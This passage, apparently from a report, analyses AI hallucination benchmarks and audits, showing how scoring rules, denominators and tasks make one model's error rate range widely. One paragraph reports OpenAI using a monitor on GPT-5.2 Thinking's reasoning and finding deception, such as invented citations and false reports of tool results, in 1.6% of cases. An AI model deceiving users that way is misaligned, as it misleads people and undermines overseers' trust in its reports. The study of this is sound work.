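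These figures were measured under one instruction, which doesn't tell the models how much worse an error is than an abstention. GPT-5-mini's abstention rate on SimpleQA changed greatly depending on what it was told about the scoring, and the same might be true of Fable. The 22% therefore depends on both Fable's knowledge and its default willingness to guess, which a user might be able to change with a sentence in the prompt.

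### Upgrades that add right and wrong answers together

Fable 5.1 is an example of this trade-off. Its accuracy on the original questions was 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Fable 5 and the highest that Artificial Analysis had measured, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose from 22.0% to 23.8%. This matched the 1.8-point rise in right answers, so the net score stayed the same. Fable 5.1 abstained on only 6.6% of the questions, although it failed to answer 32.8% correctly.

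Anthropic's cheaper Opus models changed in a similar way. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 improved by 7 points on AA-Omniscience over Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. According to the article, this is because Opus 5 answers more often when it is uncertain. A buyer who saw only one of these results would expect either fewer false statements from Opus 5 or many more, depending on which one they saw.

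However, Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate can rise when a model learns more, even if it makes no more errors, because the denominator excludes right answers. If a future version of Fable 5.1 correctly answered five of the 9.5 questions per hundred on which Fable 5.1 had abstained or been partly right, and nothing else changed, it would still get 22.1% of the questions wrong. But its hallucination rate would rise from 70% to 83%, because the denominator would fall from 31.6 to 26.6 questions per hundred.

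The same problem affects the Intelligence Index, the company's overall ranking of models. AA-Omniscience contributes 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. Fable 5.1's figures on version 1.1 give it 6.84 + 1.50 = 8.34 points out of 15. The improved version would get only 7.34 + 0.84 = 8.18, even though it is better on every question where the two differ. The overall error rate and the net score don't have this problem, and the net score would rise from 46.3 to 51.3. The percentages right, wrong and abstained are a safer guide than the hallucination rate for judging whether an upgrade has made a model more or less reliable.

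### Differences between subjects

The best model in one subject may not be the best in another. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A hospital that chose by the overall ranking would have picked Claude 4.1 Opus, although Grok 4 did better on health questions. Among weaker models, Grok 4 Fast came 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

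None of this shows whether models make more errors about health than about law. Artificial Analysis colours its chart separately for each subject, from green for the best model to red for the worst, so the chart compares models within a subject, not subjects with each other. Raw error rates wouldn't show this either. If models got more of the legal questions wrong, law might be harder for them, or the agent might just have written harder questions about it.

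Results for narrow topics are also unreliable. Version 1.1 averages 71 questions for each of its 42 topics, so few that luck can put one model several points ahead of another. Jackson and colleagues warn against using their 600 public questions to compare domains. They also acknowledge that every question is in English and that many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. A high score in law is therefore weak evidence that a model knows Brazilian law, for example.

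### Are the tests too artificial?

One complaint is that AA-Omniscience, like SimpleQA, favours hard questions. This raises both the overall error rate and the error rate among answers given. Suppose a model is asked 6,000 questions and gets 4,200 right and 1,200 wrong, abstaining on the other 600. The testers then delete 2,000 easy questions that every model gets right.

| | All 6,000 questions | After deleting 2,000 easy ones |
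|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 55% |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 30% |
| Error rate among answers given | 22% | 35% |
| Net score | 50 | 25 |
| Hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis) | 67% | 67% |

The model has not changed, but its overall error rate has risen by half. Only the hallucination rate stays the same, because it ignores right answers and the model had answered all the deleted questions correctly. Ignoring right answers makes this rate misleading as a measure of improvement, but it also makes the rate fairly robust to the number of easy questions in a test. The rate still depends on the type of hard questions, because a model may be better at detecting that it lacks information about an unfamiliar field than that it is missing one detail of a familiar one.

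Jackson and colleagues concede that using GPT-5 to write, filter and revise the questions might favour models from the same family. The first results show no obvious sign of a large advantage, since GPT-5 had a clearly negative net score.

The lack of web search is a more serious limitation, since many chatbots can look up obscure facts. Jackson and colleagues reply that a model needs knowledge to search well. Their example is a question about "MCP" in a context where it clearly means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that doesn't recognise the abbreviation might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

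They also suggest that a model that recalls few facts but abstains readily could work well with search, since it would search when it needed to. This is plausible. The instructions count "I need tools to answer this" as an abstention, so Argon may decline many questions that it would look up if it could. Fable 5.1 might still answer some of the 22% from memory without searching, and get them wrong. But a closed-book test can't show whether either model would do this with search available.

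The last objection is that right-or-wrong grading has no place for hedged answers. A person who isn't sure can say "probably Alvin Goldman", which is more useful than silence and less misleading than a flat assertion. The AA-Omniscience rules make some allowance for this. In one of the examples for the grader, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. In the sample reply, the model says it doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The right answer is Ginet, and the reply counts as an abstention because it begins by admitting ignorance.

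"Probably Alvin Goldman" would presumably count as wrong, exactly like a confident "Alvin Goldman", because the grader may record an abstention only if the model declines, says explicitly that it doesn't know, or asks for more context or tools. The instruction to give just the answer adds to the problem, because a model that follows it has little room to express doubt short of declining altogether. In a normal conversation, some of Fable 5.1's errors might well have come with a warning. The objection is therefore a good reason not to read the 22% as a rate of confident falsehoods. But it doesn't explain away the gap between Fable 5.1 and Argon, since both had the same instruction and the same option to abstain, and Argon abstained far more often.

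Testers could require models to give a confidence score with each answer. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very difficult academic questions that Artificial Analysis also uses, does this. If AA-Omniscience did too, testers could distinguish a wrong answer given with 55% confidence from one given with 99%.

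## Controlled tests with documents, web search and long answers

Closed-book tests leave out much of what people do with chatbots, such as summarizing a report, searching the web or asking for several paragraphs with references. Testers have built separate benchmarks for these uses, and the same model can have an error rate of 14% on one and 86% on another. The tasks differ in difficulty, and the error rate can be the share of summaries, responses or individual claims that contain errors, depending on the benchmark.

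### Summaries checked against their source

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, runs a leaderboard that tests whether models can summarise an article without adding anything to it. Vectara gives each model the article and tells it to use only the information provided, draw no inferences, and keep the summary to a fifth of the article's length. If the text is unreadable or insufficient, the model should reply with a fixed statement that it can't summarise it. Vectara's own detection program, HHEM, gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

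The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that fail. It excludes articles that a model declined to summarise, so a model could improve its rate by refusing the difficult ones. Vectara therefore also publishes an answer rate, and its launch ranking of the 25 best models included only those that had summarised at least 95% of the articles.

This is a response-level rate, so a summary with five invented details counts the same as a summary with one. If each summary made ten claims and errors fell at random, a rate of 4% would mean that about 0.4% of the claims lacked support. Omissions don't count, so a summary can miss the main point of an article and still pass. A model that copied out a few sentences would probably almost never fail.

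The choice of articles has a large effect on the rates. The original leaderboard used 1,000 articles, and over time the leading models came to have similar rates. Vectara replaced the set with more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens (very roughly 24,000 words). They range from simpler texts, such as a first-person news story about panic attacks, to harder ones, such as a page from a technical manual on how a chip's pin states determine the order in which a device tries its start-up options. Rates are generally higher on the new set than on the old one. They are consistently higher for complex articles than for simple ones, and tend to rise with length.

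When the new version came out in late 2025, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Several of the most capable models of the time had much higher rates, with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all above 10% and Gemini 3 Pro at 13.6%, possibly because models trained to reason at length tend to add inferences, which the instructions forbid. Even a true and useful inference can count as an error, so a low rate is evidence that a model sticks to its source, not that it is reliable in general. The ranking also depends on the grader, and *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which Vectara staff helped to write, introduced another grader, FaithJudge, to make such comparisons more reliable.

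### Four abilities, four scores

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), from Google, combines four tests. According to Google DeepMind, the grounding test requires a response based on a supplied document, and the memory test consists of short factual questions to be answered without tools. In the search test, the model has to look up information and combine it correctly, and in the image test it answers questions about pictures. InfoQ (2026) reports a total of 3,513 examples, some public and the rest private. Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, holds the private examples and runs the models on them.

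Each of the four scores is an accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's response passed, and the overall FACTS Score is their unweighted average. On the memory test, answering "I don't know" therefore lowers a model's score as much as inventing an answer. In the original version of the grounding test, a response failed if it contained an unsupported claim or said too little to meet the user's request. The second condition prevents models from scoring well by writing very little to avoid errors, which Vectara's test allows.

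When the FACTS benchmark launched in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with a FACTS Score of 68.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed with 62.1 and GPT-5 with 61.8, according to The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*. *The FACTS Leaderboard* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0 for grounding but only 46.1 for images. The FACTS Score is the average of these two scores and those for memory and search, so the model's memory and search scores must average about 80.

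The 31 points that the best models lost include abstentions as well as false statements, and they come from four deliberately difficult tests, one of which is about pictures. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an AI-generated summary for journalists, misreads these scores when it reports that the best models get facts wrong about a third of the time.

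### Long answers, claim by claim

Tests of long answers began in 2023 with FActScore, which split model-written biographies into single claims and checked each claim against Wikipedia. LongFact followed in 2024 with prompts about a wider range of concepts and objects. Its automatic grader, SAFE, searches the web for evidence.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) explains how SAFE works. A model first extracts claims that make sense on their own. For each claim, it writes a search query, reads the snippets that Google returns, and uses them to write a better query. After five rounds, it decides whether the results support the claim. This works well for facts that an encyclopedia would contain. But the model sees only snippets, so it may reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table deep in a document, or accept a false one because an ambiguous snippet seems to confirm it.

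The early tests, FActScore and LongFact, have also become easy for good models. In 2025 OpenAI ran seven of its models on both without web browsing. The share of false claims ranged from 3.7% to 37.7% on FActScore. On LongFact it was at most 10% for every model and about 1% for several.

HalluHard responds to both problems. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. In one legal question, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse. The night before the assault, he told a witness that he was about to visit his mother a thousand miles away, and the model must decide whether the witness may testify to this. A second model then plays the user and writes two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far. The model under test must cite sources for its factual claims in each answer.

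The grader takes up to five claims from each response and looks for the source cited for each, reading the full text where it can, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited the right paper for SimpleQA but described the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", although according to the paper, the answers must not change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper existed would have missed the error.

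For law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. For programming, it is the share of responses that contain at least one invented item, such as a software package that doesn't exist or a made-up function in a real package. Fan and colleagues grade programming by the response because a model may define a function earlier in its response, and a grader who saw only one line would wrongly conclude that the function was invented.

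Average rates across the 17 set-ups ranged from 30.2% for the best, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, to 85.1% for the worst, the tiny GPT-5-nano without search. All these models date from 2025, so the best current ones would probably do better.

A true claim counts as an error if the source attached to it is wrong, so these rates don't show that most of what the models wrote was false. A model without search has to cite sources from memory, which is much harder than knowing the fact. On research questions, 39% of the claims by Opus 4.5 without search had a faulty reference, and 84% had content that the grader couldn't confirm from the source. An unsupported citation is a serious error in a court filing even if the claim is true, but the 84% greatly exaggerates the problem for someone who only wants to know roughly how a statistical method works.

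On the tasks with citations, error rates also rose from one turn to the next, apparently because models build on their own earlier mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first response appeared again later. In programming, the rate tended to fall, since those conversations usually start with a broad request and narrow to fixing a single function. A single-question test can therefore understate or overstate the errors in a longer conversation.

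A claim-level rate also doesn't measure how much a response contains. A model could score well by making a few safe claims, so many such tests also measure how many of the relevant facts a response covers. HalluHard's limit of five claims per response only partly solves this problem. On the legal questions, at least, GPT-5.2 made more claims at its highest reasoning setting than with reasoning switched off (1,477 against 1,267), and its error rate was lower (25.7% against 46.4%). However, it did worse at the medium setting than at the low one, and extra reasoning made almost no difference to Opus 4.5.

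### What web search changes

Web search removes most errors on short factual questions. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly without web search, and Fan and colleagues cite 95.1% for the same model with it. On FActScore, OpenAI found error rates of 1.0% to 5.7% for the five models it tested with browsing.

Search helps less when a model has to write a detailed answer and support it. The table shows hallucination rates on HalluHard for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search.

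| | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search cut Opus's error rate by about two thirds in research and medicine but raised it slightly in programming. GPT-5.2-thinking's error rate halved in programming and rose slightly on legal cases. Opus has the higher average error rate without search but the lower one with it, so a closed-book comparison would have led a user with a search-enabled chatbot to choose the less accurate model.

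On research questions, web search cut the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but it cut the share with unsupported content only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found, so a model might have cited a real paper after reading only its abstract or a search snippet. An unsupported claim that cites a real paper is arguably harder for a user to catch than an invented reference, because clicking the link seems to confirm the claim.

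For Opus, unsupported content fell much further, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues think this is probably because Opus cited encyclopedic sources considerably more often than GPT-5.2-thinking, which more often found research papers. A claim taken from an encyclopedia page is easier to get right, so the larger drop doesn't necessarily mean that Opus reads its sources more carefully. An encyclopedia page may also be a poorer source for a specialist.

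### Subjects, languages and false premises

Differences between the questions may partly explain why models without search appear far more reliable on law than on medicine in the table. The legal questions include bar-exam problems about well-known rules, while the medical ones require details of particular published guidelines. Vectara also found consistent differences between article subjects, even though the models it tested were given the text, so lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The style and complexity of the writing probably matter too.

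Fan and colleagues used 350 short questions on art, geography, history, research and science to separate the effect of subject from that of obscurity. Using the same question templates, they asked about real works by lesser-known artists and real papers with fewer than 50 citations, as well as artworks and papers they had made up. Models tended to answer wrongly about the obscure items and abstain on the invented ones, and the subject made little visible difference.

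Their explanation is that an invented title isn't in the training data, while there is just enough about an obscure real one to make a guess seem worthwhile. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that a model will guess if it has some chance of being right. A good score on questions about fictitious things is therefore weak evidence that a model will admit ignorance about a minor but real court case.

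A false premise is harder to detect if the rest of the material is real. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani) tests this with 204 questions about a metric that the document doesn't contain, much as a user might ask for a customer turnover figure that a company's annual report never mentions. The relevant material sits at the beginning, middle or end of the longest text the model can process. In the August 2026 results, GPT-5.5 passed 98.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, but Claude Opus 4.8 passed only 81.4% of the time, less often than several cheaper Chinese models.

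Claude Fable 5 passed every time, but it ran as an agent, able to work in several steps, so its result isn't strictly comparable. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, Fable 5 had a hallucination rate of 63.6%, compared with about 36% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 was therefore much more likely to guess when it couldn't recall an answer, but better at detecting that a document lacked the answer.

There is less evidence on how error rates vary by language. *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, from a laboratory at the University of Hong Kong, tested 37 Chinese and American models in Chinese. The models were better at staying faithful to a given text than at getting facts right, so the gap between grounded and factual tests also appears outside English. But the researchers didn't ask the models the same questions in English, so the results can't show whether a model makes more errors in Chinese. For users who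 work in another language, error rates from English tests are a rough guide at best, especially for facts that people have mostly written about in one language.

### One model, many error rates

Most of these tests have results for Gemini 3 Pro from roughly the same period. The rates below come from the testers' own figures. For SimpleQA Verified and FACTS, which report accuracy, the rate is 100% minus accuracy.

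| Test | What the rate counts | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara | Summaries with unsupported information | 13.6% |
| SimpleQA Verified, no search | Questions not answered correctly | 27.9% |
| FACTS, grounding | Responses that didn't pass | 31.0% |
| HalluHard, programming, no search | Responses with at least one invented package, function or argument | 31.7% |
| FACTS, images | Responses that didn't pass | 53.9% |
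| HalluHard, medical guidelines, no search | Claims that their cited source doesn't support | 85.9% |

Even between the two tests of faithfulness to a document, error rates differ by a factor of more than two. Vectara always requests a short summary, while FACTS may require a fuller response and penalises an incomplete one. The 85.9% rate is the highest because the model had to produce both detailed medical claims and supporting documents from memory.

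DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a low-cost model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a more extreme case. Its reported hallucination rate is 4.2% on Vectara's leaderboard but 96.5% on the first version of AA-Omniscience. The two tests may have used different builds of the model, because developers often update a model without giving it a new number. When DeepSeek released a new build of the earlier V4 Flash in July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its net score rose by 7 points to −16, entirely because it hallucinated less often. But a change would have to be far larger than that to explain a gap of 92 points.

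Most of the gap comes from the difference between the tasks. Vectara's test only requires the model to restate part of an article that contains everything it needs, while AA-Omniscience requires it to recall an obscure fact or decline to answer if it can't. A model can be good at restating a text and still almost never decline to answer when it can't recall a fact.

The denominators widen the gap further. Vectara divides by all the summaries the model wrote, most of which are fine. Artificial Analysis divides only by the questions the model didn't get right, so if a model got 35% right, a rate of 96.5% would mean that it answered about 63% of all questions wrongly. Both rates could be accurate, and it would be reasonable to use such a model to summarize meeting notes but not to ask it for a legal citation from memory.

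### What an average hides

Google DeepMind bases its case for a composite score on the same observation. Its researchers argue, as The Decoder reports, that tests of isolated skills give an incomplete picture of a model's reliability, since a model may summarise documents very well and fail completely at recalling facts. A developer can't get a high FACTS Score by improving one skill alone. Real tasks also combine skills. For example, a chatbot that searches the web needs some knowledge to choose a query and must then stick to what it finds. Most people don't know in advance which skills they will need, so an average over several is a better basis for choosing a general-purpose chatbot than Vectara's rate or AA-Omniscience's alone.

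An average score can mislead users if its weights don't match how they use a model. The FACTS Score gives images a quarter of the total, which is too much for someone who never uploads one. Without the image test, Gemini 3 Pro's average would rise from 68.8 to about 76. Users can also choose the wrong model if they rely on an average. In HalluHard, Opus 4.5 with search has a lower average hallucination rate than GPT-5.2-thinking with search, but a programmer should prefer GPT-5.2-thinking, whose rate in programming is about half as high. The HalluHard average is also hard to interpret because it combines three rates per claim with one rate per response. FACTS publishes its four scores separately, so users can apply their own weights.

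Error rates can differ widely even within one narrow type of task. *HalluWorld* (2026) compares models' statements with artificial reference worlds, and reports results for the 12 hardest combinations of level and text format in one set of these worlds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hallucinated 20.0% of the time on average, but its rate ranged from 0% in two of the combinations to 56.1% in another. GPT-5.5 with reasoning had a slightly lower average, 17.1%. Its rate was only 25.0% in the combination where Sonnet did worst, but it hallucinated 22.9% of the time in one of the two where Sonnet made no errors.

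## Error rates observed in deployed chatbots

Testers choose benchmark questions, often because models get them wrong. To measure how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use, testers need a sample of what people really ask. The companies that run the chatbots have one, but they grade their own products. Independent auditors usually have to write or collect their own questions. OpenAI's late-2025 figures put major errors at about 6% of ChatGPT responses, while outside audits between 2024 and 2026 found faults in a sixth to more than half of the answers they graded.

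### OpenAI's estimates from real conversations

For the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI had its old and new models answer prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing enabled. A grading model with web access then extracted the factual claims from each response and looked for errors. People who checked the same claims agreed with the grading model 75% of the time. OpenAI reported the share of claims with a major or minor error and the share of responses with at least one major error.

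OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its responses had a major error. For gpt-5-main, which handled most questions, the rates were 9.6% and 11.6%. A typical ChatGPT user was therefore more than twice as likely to get a major error as the best model's rate would suggest.

In December 2025, OpenAI published results on the same two measures for GPT-5.2, shown as charts in *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The first two columns below give the values that Aigazine, a news site, reported from the card. The last column comes from a Mashable article, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, claiming it hallucinates less* (2025).

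| Model (Thinking version) | False claims, with search | Responses with a major error, with search | Responses with a major error, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% | 10.9% |

Mashable calls its figures an "average hallucination rate" and doesn't specify whether they refer to claims or responses. They almost certainly refer to responses, because they fit the share of ChatGPT answers without errors that OpenAI lists in its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025). For GPT-5.1, that share was 91.2% with search and 87.3% without, which leaves exactly the 8.8% and 12.7% in the table. For GPT-5.2, it was 93.9% and 88.0%, which leaves error rates of 6.1% and 12.0%, slightly higher than the figures reported from the card. OpenAI ran the launch tests at the maximum reasoning effort, and the card may have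 used a different setting. On either figure, about one GPT-5.2 response in 17 had an error when the model could search.

The announcement says that responses with errors became 30% less common, while in the card OpenAI describes the new model as level with earlier ones or only a little better. Both descriptions fit a fall from 8.8% to 6.1% in the share of responses with errors, which is a relative reduction of 30% but an absolute reduction of fewer than three responses in every hundred.

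The two cards also give different error rates for GPT-5. In August the rates were 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses, and in December they were 1.1% and 7.3%. OpenAI warns that it tests the latest versions of older models, so GPT-5 itself may have changed. But it is hard to see how an update could make so many fewer claims false and so many more responses seriously wrong. OpenAI more likely changed the prompts, the grader or the way it splits responses into claims. Comparing GPT-5's August rate of 4.5% with GPT-5.2's 0.8% would suggest that the rate of false claims fell by more than 80%. The December figures, which compare the models side by side, show a drop of about a quarter.

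Web search roughly halved the share of responses with a major error, from 10.9% to 5.8% for GPT-5.2. Search helped less here than on SimpleQA, where it eliminates most errors. Real requests are often broader than a question about a single name or date, and some concern things that a search can't settle.

OpenAI also sorted the prompts by subject. With browsing, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events and news. This must be a rate per claim, because otherwise the rates in these areas would be far lower than in ChatGPT use in general. Outside auditors have also tested three of the five subjects and found much worse results.

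Before releasing GPT-5.2 Thinking, OpenAI tested it on some real users and had another model check its reasoning for signs of deception, which that model found 1.6% of the time. Deception here includes invented facts and citations, false reports about what a tool returned, and answers more confident than the reasoning behind them. It excludes honest mistakes, such as repeating a false statement from an unreliable web page, so the 1.6% can't be used as an error rate.

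OpenAI's estimates have a great advantage over any benchmark because their mix of requests is close to what users send, but they don't apply equally to everyone. The December figures are for the Thinking model, and the launch figures are for its highest effort setting, which many people never use. OpenAI says its research set-up may produce slightly different output from ChatGPT. The error rate also depends on how many of the prompts ask for facts. If half of them asked for a poem or a reworded email, and those responses contained no factual claims, an overall rate of 5.8% would mean a rate of 11.6% among the responses that did contain them.

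### From false claims to faulty responses

A claim-level rate of 0.8% and a response-level rate of 5.8% sound like descriptions of two different products. They are compatible because a response usually contains several claims. If a response makes *n* claims, each with a chance *p* of being false, and the errors are independent, then:

share of responses with an error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.8%, the chance of at least one error is 5.5% in a response with seven claims and 6.2% in one with eight, so the two published figures match at about 7.4 claims per response. This length is plausible because gpt-5-thinking averaged 7.2 correct claims per response in the August test.

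The match is weaker evidence for independence than it looks, because seven claims per response is also about the lowest number possible. If 5.8 of every 100 responses contain an error, those 100 responses contain at least 5.8 false claims. If false claims make up only 0.8% of all claims, there must be at least 725 claims, or 7.25 per response. (Rounding in the published rates could move this minimum to between about 6.8 and 7.8.) If errors were independent, there would be about 7.4 claims per response, barely more than the minimum, because two errors would rarely fall in the same response.

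If errors cluster, responses must be longer to produce the same published rates. With 20 claims each, 100 responses would contain 2,000 claims, of which 16 would be false. Those 16 could occur in 5.8 responses, an average of nearly three each. The published rates are the same whether or not errors cluster, but the faulty responses are much worse when they do.

There are good reasons to expect errors to cluster in certain responses. A model that misunderstands a question, or takes its facts from the wrong company's annual report, will make several false claims in a row. Fan and colleagues found that models build on their own earlier mistakes in a conversation, and the same can happen within one response. Errors also concentrate in responses to harder requests. In addition, the formula doesn't strictly apply to OpenAI's figures, because OpenAI counts every error in the claim-level rate but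 only major ones in the response-level rate.

The August results show how badly it can fail. The claims per response below are calculated from OpenAI's count of correct claims.

| | False claims | Claims per response | Responses with any error, if errors were independent | Responses with a major error, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.5 | 29% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 6.5 | 48% | 11.6% |
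| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 8.8 | 70% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 7.8 | 66% | 20.6% |

The formula predicts three to six times as many faulty responses as OpenAI measured. Clustering probably explains some of the gap, as does variation in length, since a few very long responses could contain many of the false claims. But most of the gap must come from minor errors. At 7.5 claims per response, gpt-5-thinking made about 34 false claims per 100 responses. If all of those were major errors, they would have to fall within the 4.8 responses per 100 that OpenAI measured as faulty. Those responses would then average about seven false claims each, making them almost entirely false.

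The error rate that matters to a user depends on how they use the response. Someone who uses only one fact from a long response faces something like the claim-level risk, although that fact may well be harder to get right than the background around it. Someone who forwards the whole response to a client faces the response-level risk. If 5.8% of responses contain a major error, and errors occur independently across responses, a person who reads 20 responses a week has about a 70% chance of encountering at least one major error that week.

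### Conversations that users flagged

The baseline safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) have no section on factual errors, although OpenAI had by then developed a good way to estimate them. It took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, deleted the last response, had the new model write another, and labelled the results automatically. From these it estimated, for example, that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy. In the card, OpenAI applies the method only to forbidden content and deception.

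OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance (Peters, *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*). OpenAI also reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Users can't work out from these relative reductions how often the model is wrong. A 52.5% reduction could take the rate from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to just under 1%, and only in the second case might it be reasonable to stop checking its claims.

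The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses only conversations in which users of earlier OpenAI models had reported a factual error. OpenAI removed identifying details from these conversations and had Astra respond. It then measured how often the new response contained any error and how often it repeated the error the user had reported. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at the fastest settings with the least reasoning.

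OpenAI warns that the absolute rates should be much higher than in ordinary use and that readers shouldn't treat them as production rates. The warning is right, but the comparison also has problems. If many of the flagged errors came from GPT-5.6 Sol or its close relatives, the test favours Astra, much as the first AA-Omniscience questions favoured later models. The test also leaves out errors that users didn't notice, such as an invented court case that nobody looked up, which may do more harm than a wrong date that the user spots at once. Some users will also have flagged true statements.

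The test is still useful to OpenAI because it concentrates on known weaknesses and shows whether a new model has corrected them, but it can't replace an estimate of how often ChatGPT is wrong. Fortune (2026), in an article about OpenAI's changes to some of Astra's launch scores, cites two Stanford researchers who complain that the card doesn't always explain its tests properly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November, so the Astra card describes OpenAI's practice as of September, which may have changed since.

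### News and public affairs

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a large outside audit of how chatbots handle news, run by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 responses in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, and context.

"News Integrity in AI Assistants", a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found at least one significant problem in 45% of chatbot responses to questions about the news. The most common problem was poor sourcing, such as missing or misleading attribution, which affected 31% of responses. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. The 20% figure is therefore a better measure of how often chatbots get the news wrong than the 45% reported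 in headlines.

The overall rate of 45% is an average over four assistants and doesn't describe any one of them well. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its responses, largely because of its sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the sample, the other three averaged about 35%.

The audit is strong evidence that the problem extends beyond English and beyond one country. Trained journalists are also better placed than a grading model to judge whether a summary of a political dispute is fair. But the organisers chose the questions, so the results don't measure how often people get bad answers to their own questions about the news. The broadcasters also have a stake in how chatbots use and credit their work, which may have made them strict about sourcing. The responses date from the first half of 2025, before the release of GPT-5 and two generations of Gemini.

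For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. They graded the responses to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political subjects. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

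Full Fact describes the results as mixed. The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive ones. Several presented old information as current or missed a change of policy. Some gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. Such an answer could count as right for a reader in England but wrong for one in Scotland.

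Daily repetition reveals inconsistency that a single round of testing can't. If a chatbot gets a question right on six days out of seven, a tester who asks once will most likely record it as correct, but one user in seven will get the wrong answer. Repetition doesn't add new questions to the sample, however. Ten weeks of daily testing produce 1,540 responses from each chatbot but cover only 22 questions. A chatbot that always fails on one of them loses 4.5 percentage points, and its score could have been higher with a different question in its place. The benchmark is therefore much better at detecting inconsistency than at estimating how often chatbots are wrong about public affairs.

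Full Fact's own work shows how much the choice of questions matters. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and the royal family. Multiple models responded with misinformation, sometimes even after Full Fact had published articles on the claims. Fresh rumours are a harder test than settled questions about voter ID because there may be little reliable text about them and a lot of unreliable text. A user who asks a chatbot about a viral picture should expect worse results than the 22-question benchmark suggests.

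### Money, medicine and law

In September 2026 the British company Saturn published an audit of chatbots' answers to questions about debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions, inheritance tax and retirement. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that Saturn put 121 questions to each of 18 models five times and graded more than 10,000 responses. Across the 17 models still in use, 43% of responses passed.

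More than half of the other 57% failed because they left out required information, rather than because they said something false. To pass, a response had to contain every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. Leaving out a required figure, limit or deadline accounted for 18.4% of the failures, and other kinds of incompleteness for 37.1%. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% and outdated ones for 2.3%.

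Multiplying these shares by 57% gives a rate for all responses:

| | Share of failures | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or missing a required item | 55.5% | 31.6% |
| Invented a rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
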